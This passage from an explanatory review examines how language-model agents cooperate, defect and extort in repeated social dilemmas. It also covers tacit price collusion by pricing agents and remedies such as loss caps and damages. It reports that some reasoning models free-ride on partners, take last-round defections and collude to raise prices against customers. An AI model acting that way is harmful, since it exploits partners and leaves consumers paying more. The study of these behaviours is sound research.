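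These were ordinary learners, so the results are weak evidence about how sensitive LOLA or later methods are. They show that training can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists, so a developer should test the finished agents rather than rely on the training method.

### Language models under new conditions

A company that builds an agent on another company's language model may have no control over the model's training. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, measured how much the later stages of training change cooperation. They compared three versions from each of seven families of open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. The base version has learned to predict text, the fine-tuned version has also learned from example answers, and the aligned version has had further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same version played each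 other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

| Version | Change in cooperation when 40 rounds are visible instead of 2 (average of six games) | Cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 point | 54% |
| Fine-tuned | −8 points | 14% |
| Aligned | −11 points | 10% |

The base models' 54% barely moved when the payoffs changed, so these models may have been choosing almost at random rather than out of a willingness to cooperate.

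A test with single decisions can rank models in the wrong order for repeated play. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, aligned models volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than fine-tuned ones in a single decision but 7 points less often in repeated play. Each model played only with copies of itself, so the effect of a longer history on play with strangers is unknown.

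In theory, repetition sustains cooperation because a partner can reward or punish later, but language models may not respond to it this way. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. The model Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, while Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% when partners changed. A developer therefore couldn't attribute either model's cooperation with changing partners to the prospect of future rounds with the same partner.

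Wording can affect cooperation as much as incentives do. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, put three recent models in a simulated economy where each instance earns credits to pay for its upkeep and shuts down if it runs out. They changed only whether the other model was described as a "continuation" or a "fork" of the same instance. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a "continuation" 10,000 extra credits but almost never did so for a "fork".

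Perrault and Wilder also varied the incentives, which helps to predict when cooperation will last. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more to their partners when told that future partners would see their choices, so they would probably cooperate less on a platform without records. Both cooperated less when told that they were in a repeated evaluation scored by average credits. Claude Fable 5.1 treated most partners' credits as equal to its own, and making its choices public had little effect on its behaviour. Its cooperation would probably outlast a reputation system, but an agent that cooperates regardless of what it gets back has a greater need for a cap on losses. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in one setting may not predict their behaviour in another.

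### Varied partners and adaptive limits

Designers who rely on training can respond by widening the range of partners. Mixed partner pools led to cooperation in Weis and colleagues' experiments, and a developer could add agents with other conventions, learning rates and descriptions of the game. Language models may already handle some of this variety. In a tournament reported in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), they played against 240 classical strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and matched or beat the best of them. They also responded within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy. But these strategies are well known, and descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem also implies that no pool can prepare an agent for every partner.

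Designers who rely on a cap can let the amount at risk follow the partner's behaviour, as ARCTIC's risk capital does. The value of this depends on how closely the partners in use resemble those in training. Suppose that every partner in a 100-round version of the running game either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Measured against the guaranteed 25 points, an unconditional cooperator gains 50 points with the first kind and loses 25 with the second. An agent that plays tit-for-tat gains the same 50 but loses only 1/4:

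| Partners that reciprocate | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | +42.5 | +45.0 |
| 1 in 10 | −17.5 | +4.8 |

If the developer trained the agent for the first population and the agent meets that population, the cap adds little. If the agent meets the second population instead, the cap turns a large average loss into a small gain. A developer can use both methods, since an agent that practises with varied partners can still keep track of its losses.

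### A test with strangers

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that comes close to the test needed to resolve this disagreement. Entrants wrote code to guide a language model without knowing which scenarios or partners it would face in the final evaluation. Copies of an entrant's agent made up most of the players in some scenarios and a minority in others. The five best agents then played each other. Agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

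The contest rewarded cooperation in scenarios designed to make it worthwhile, so it can't show how much an agent would lose to a hostile partner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* adds that language models may know the classic games from their training data or recognise that they are in a test. It recommends measuring separate properties of agents, including how easily others can exploit them.

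A more decisive test could work as follows:

1. Several developers separately train agents for the same game, using whatever rewards, partners and conventions they like.
2. Each developer submits two copies of its agent, identical except that one has a binding cap on total losses.
3. The testers remove all training rewards and describe the game in unfamiliar terms. They pair each agent with other developers' agents, a constant defector, and a partner that builds up trust before exploiting it.
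4. They record each agent's total gain with willing partners and its total loss to hostile ones.
5. They let the agents go on learning from the ordinary payoffs, with the caps still in place, and measure again.

Submitting both copies isolates the effect of the cap, which comparing separately trained agents can't do. If the uncapped copies still cooperated with strangers after the last step and lost little more than the capped ones, training alone would be enough for a developer who controls a single agent. If the uncapped copies' losses grew with the length of the game while the capped copies kept most of the gains, the developer should accept the cap. If neither copy cooperated with other developers' agents, the remaining options would be a shared convention or a change to the game.

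## Unfair bargains, stronger opponents and harm to others

An agent can keep its losses within any limit and still get a bad deal. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the safety value is 1/4 per round and mutual cooperation gives each player 3/4, so a partner can leave the agent with a payoff between the two and keep the rest of the gains. Designers also have to consider opponents that get better at finding profitable deviations, and people outside the game who are harmed by the players' cooperation.

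### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how a player can demand most of the gains with a strategy that remembers only the last round. The extorter, X, chooses a factor χ and enforces this relation with its partner, Y:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

Here s_X and s_Y are the players' average payoffs per round in a long game. Whatever Y does, X gains χ times as much as Y over mutual defection. With the running payoffs, X has to cooperate with the following probabilities:

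- 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) after both cooperated;
- 1 − φ(3χ + 1) after X cooperated and Y defected;
- φ(χ + 3) after X defected and Y cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

X can choose any positive φ up to 1/(3χ + 1). With χ = 1 and φ = 1/4, the strategy is tit-for-tat. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/10, the four probabilities are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, so X cooperates 60% of the time after Y cooperates and never after Y defects.

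Each time Y cooperates, it gives up 1/4 and has a 60% chance of getting 3/4 in the next round, an expected net gain of 0.20. X receives 3/4 and has a 60% chance of giving up 1/4, an expected net gain of 0.60. Y therefore does best by cooperating in every round. It then averages 0.45 per round, while X averages 0.85. Together they get 1.30 per round, less than the 1.50 from mutual cooperation.

Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory doesn't help Y, because X's score is the same as if Y had used some short-memory strategy. They also simulated partners that improved their own scores in small steps against an extorter with χ = 5. In every run, the extorter ended up with the highest score its strategy allows. As χ grows, Y's gain from cooperating shrinks towards zero, but X's average score stays below 11/12.

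This outcome passes the tests for both safety and stability. Y gets 0.45, well above its safety value, so its guarantee holds. If Y tracks its risk capital, the total grows by 0.20 per round, as it would with a more trustworthy partner. X's strategy is also fully safe if X defects in the first round, because X then cooperates only after receiving at least twice what it puts at risk. Since both players get more than 1/4, the folk theorem implies that patient players can divide the gains this way in equilibrium.

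Roman and colleagues concede that an agent like theirs could be pushed into accepting less than its fair share, as long as it gets more than the safety value. Changing the game doesn't ensure a fair division either, since if only one agent is allowed to propose a contract, it can demand nearly all the gains.

### When mutual extortion ends in equal shares

Some training methods produce cooperation through extortion. In work by Meulemans and colleagues, for example, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners and then to cooperate with each other. This raises the question of when such training leads to an equal division.

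Whether extortion leads to an unfair outcome seems to depend on whether both agents can learn to resist it. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapted during play and trained a new one against it with A2C. The new agent averaged about 1.25 per round, compared with the 1 it would have received from mutual cooperation. The frozen agent could respond within a game but couldn't learn to resist. When two extorters train against each other, however, each can change the other's policy.

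Extortion between equals doesn't last. If two extorters with χ = 3 meet, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Each then gets 1/4, so both have a reason to lower their demands. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution within one population, though it can help cooperation to emerge. Extortion does much better when the two players belong to distinct populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, because extorters then never meet each other.

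Buying and selling agents from different companies are more like two populations than a single one. If the sellers' agents keep learning and the buyers' agents don't, an unequal division could last. The Prisoner's Dilemma may also make equality look easier to reach than it is, because full cooperation in that game gives both players the same payoff. In a game with several ways to cooperate, two agents could stop extorting each other and still settle on an arrangement that favours one of them.

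### What it costs to refuse

Press and Dyson compare Y's position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If Y stops cooperating, Y loses 0.20 per round and X loses 0.60. Refusing to cooperate makes sense if X might respond with a better offer, but if X never changes its strategy, Y gives up its gain and gets nothing in return.

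People often give in to extortion. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people who knew they faced a computer, and had long enough to learn, cooperated about as often with an extorter as with a generous strategy. More than half of the extorters earned a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

Recent language models mostly refuse to be extorted. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with a generous partner and 17.7% with an extorter. In the running example, a partner that cooperated this rarely with the extorter would average about 0.29, and the extorter would get only 0.36. The models often explained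 their choices as tit-for-tat. A player using tit-for-tat refuses extortion automatically, because it answers each of the extorter's defections with its own and the extorter never cooperates after a defection, so both soon defect for good.

A cheaper option is to refuse only some of the time, just often enough that extortion doesn't pay. The table gives each player's gain per round over mutual defection:

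| How often X returns cooperation | X's gain if Y always cooperates | Y's gain if Y always cooperates | Y's cooperation rate at which X gains 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 91% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.05 | 77% |

If Y cooperates slightly less often than the rate in the last column, X would earn more by returning all of Y's cooperation. Against the extorter with χ = 3, Y has to withhold cooperation in just over one round in six. This lowers Y's payoff by about 0.03 per round if X never changes, compared with 0.20 for complete refusal. An extorter that adjusts its demands to raise its own payoff would learn to be fair. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies that make extortion backfire in a similar way. Some train an adaptive partner to play generous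 tit-for-tat, and others train it to cooperate fully.

Any fairness threshold will sometimes block a deal with an honest partner. Suppose a partner plays tit-for-tat, but one in five of its cooperative moves fails for technical reasons. Its record looks just like that of an extorter that returns cooperation 80% of the time. An agent that rejected every unequal division would lose 0.35 per round by refusing to deal with this partner, while one that used partial refusal would lose about 0.03. Partners may also follow different conventions about what is fair, and Roman and colleagues leave open how an agent could tell such a partner from one that is exploiting it.

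### Opponents that reason better

In an ε-equilibrium, some player may still gain up to ε by deviating. An agent that doesn't notice this will keep cooperating, but a more capable one may notice and deviate.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without explicit reasoning in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Out of 100 trials, they cooperated in:

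| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard and extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play a public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points and groups of o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, so a user who chose the highest earner from such a group would choose the model that lowers everyone's earnings.

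Enforcement did not reliably prevent free-riding. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. An agent counted as a free-rider in a round if it contributed at most a quarter of its tokens. None of the four models without explicit reasoning ever did so, while o1-mini did in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high had mixed effects. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens out of 20, but its free-riding also rose, from 7% to 30%.

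These results concern large incentives to defect. With all seven agents in one group, a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it gives. The last round of a repeated game is a better test of a small ε, since a tit-for-tat player in the running example can gain only 1/4 by defecting there. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included ten-round social dilemmas with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 always defected on a generous partner in the last round, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

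So some current models take the ε, and a designer can't assume that an opponent will overlook it. But the scripted partners didn't respond by defecting earlier, so these experiments can't show whether cooperation between two such models would unravel. Reasoning ability is a poor guide to which models will defect. Affonso found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and which company made a model explained more of this variation than its reasoning ability, size or generation. Tewolde reports that recent models in the CoopEval tests defected in one-round dilemmas with or without reasoning.

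Better reasoning can support cooperation when the incentives favor it. As a check, de Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperating is always the better choice. The older models without explicit reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they copied a defecting partner, while the newer reasoning models always cooperated. The two generations differ in more than reasoning, so the cause is uncertain. But the result is consistent with CoopEval's simulation, where selecting for higher earnings made cooperation nearly universal once the game rewarded it.

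Incentives don't explain everything a capable agent does. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lose nothing by helping others, and there is no market. OpenAI's o3 still treated its information as something to bargain with, and used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its reasoning. An equilibrium in which players are indifferent between helping and withholding does not protect against this behavior.

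A limit on losses holds however the opponent thinks. Tit-for-tat's cap of 1/4, for example, applies against any opponent because the proof covers every possible sequence of moves. An equilibrium protects an agent only if the others competently pursue their own payoffs. More capable opponents should therefore make an exact equilibrium more reliable and an approximate one less reliable, while the loss limit stays the same. The limit assumes that the opponent can act only through moves in the game, so it offers no protection against one that changes the payoffs or tampers with the agent's software. It also doesn't stop a skilled extorter from leaving the agent just above its safety value.

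### Noise from agents that learn together

Cooperation can also break down when no agent is trying to exploit another. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that have learned to hunt stag together but keep learning. Each occasionally tries hare, and its partner can't tell an experiment from a change of strategy. If these experiments push an agent's estimate of how often its partner hunts stag below the break-even point (50% in the earlier Stag Hunt), the agent's next updates favour hare, which gives its partner a reason to switch too.

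Ganguly and colleagues show that making the agents risk-averse as a precaution makes cooperation more fragile. Stag has the more variable payoff, so penalizing variability makes it less attractive. If each agent subtracts half a standard deviation from the expected payoff of each action, the partner in the earlier Stag Hunt has to hunt stag 72% of the time, instead of 50%, before stag looks better.

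With a limit on total losses, by contrast, an agent can keep hunting stag through a bad period in which an ordinary learner would switch to hare, but only if it starts with some risk capital. If its partner hunts stag with probability q, the agent gets q on average from hunting stag, so its risk capital grows whenever q is above the safety value of 1/4.

Ganguly and colleagues propose to keep the ordinary payoffs and make the agent learn more slowly from stag hunts when its partner is unpredictable. They multiply each such update by

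τ = 1/(1 + βp(1 − p))

where p is the agent's estimate of how often its partner hunts stag and β sets the strength of the correction. With β = 1, their agent settled on cooperation, while one trained with standard PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time. The evidence for this remedy is weak, however. The partner in this test chose at random and did not learn, so it only stood in for a second learner. The paper also uses "risk-averse" for positive β in some places and negative β in others, and in a second experiment the agents labelled β = 1 and β = 2 lost much of their cooperation under heavy noise.

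### Cooperation at other people's expense

Two sellers who compete on price can face the same payoff table as two fishing crews who share a fishery. For the sellers, cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises their total payoff from 1/2 to 3/2 per round. But if that money comes from their customers, the customers lose at least 1 per round, and more if some of them stop buying. The definitions of equilibrium and safety count only the players' payoffs, so they don't distinguish the sellers' cartel from the crews' restraint, which preserves the fish.

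Pricing agents can reach this outcome without an agreement. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Researchers usually attribute this to the same kind of reward and punishment that sustains cooperation under tit-for-tat, with each seller keeping its price high because a cut would start a price war.

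*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds the same with language models. Two models that valued future profits set prices about 22% above the single-round equilibrium and explained this as a way to avoid destructive price wars. Models that valued only immediate profits priced competitively. Three patient sellers reached 36% above that equilibrium, but more slowly. Four reached 11%, and five reached only 3%. Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience, and it broke down when a language model faced a simpler Q-learning program that could not interpret the model's pricing signals.

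Conditions that help agents cooperate can therefore harm customers, and a platform owner may want to remove those conditions. Sellers seem less able to form a cartel when there are many of them and they use different pricing algorithms. Mixed-pool training might weaken this protection, since it teaches agents to work out how an unfamiliar partner plays and adapt.

Limiting a seller's losses doesn't protect its customers. It may even make collusion easier, because a seller that plays tit-for-tat can try a high price and lose very little if its rival undercuts it. A developer can add a penalty for collusion to the training objective, as Arumugam and colleagues do, but has little reason to do so if its users profit from high prices.

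Someone with power over the game can make collusion unprofitable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* points out that damages, unlike fixed fines, grow with the size and duration of the overcharge. In the running game, each colluding seller gains 1/2 per round. A fine of 10 that is sure to be imposed would deter a cartel that expects to last ten rounds but not one that expects to last 100. Damages of more than 1/2 per seller for each round would deter both. As with the fine for defecting, the damages have to be larger if some cartels escape detection.

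The owner of a platform may not want to use this power. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a form of collusion in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, so that consumers lose without any agreement having been made. Tewolde argues that tests of cooperation should identify who benefits and who loses, and lists as an open question whether mechanisms can support useful cooperation without also helping agents to collude. To answer it, testers would have to include the customers' payoffs in the payoff table and count cooperation as a success only when the players gain more than everyone else loses.
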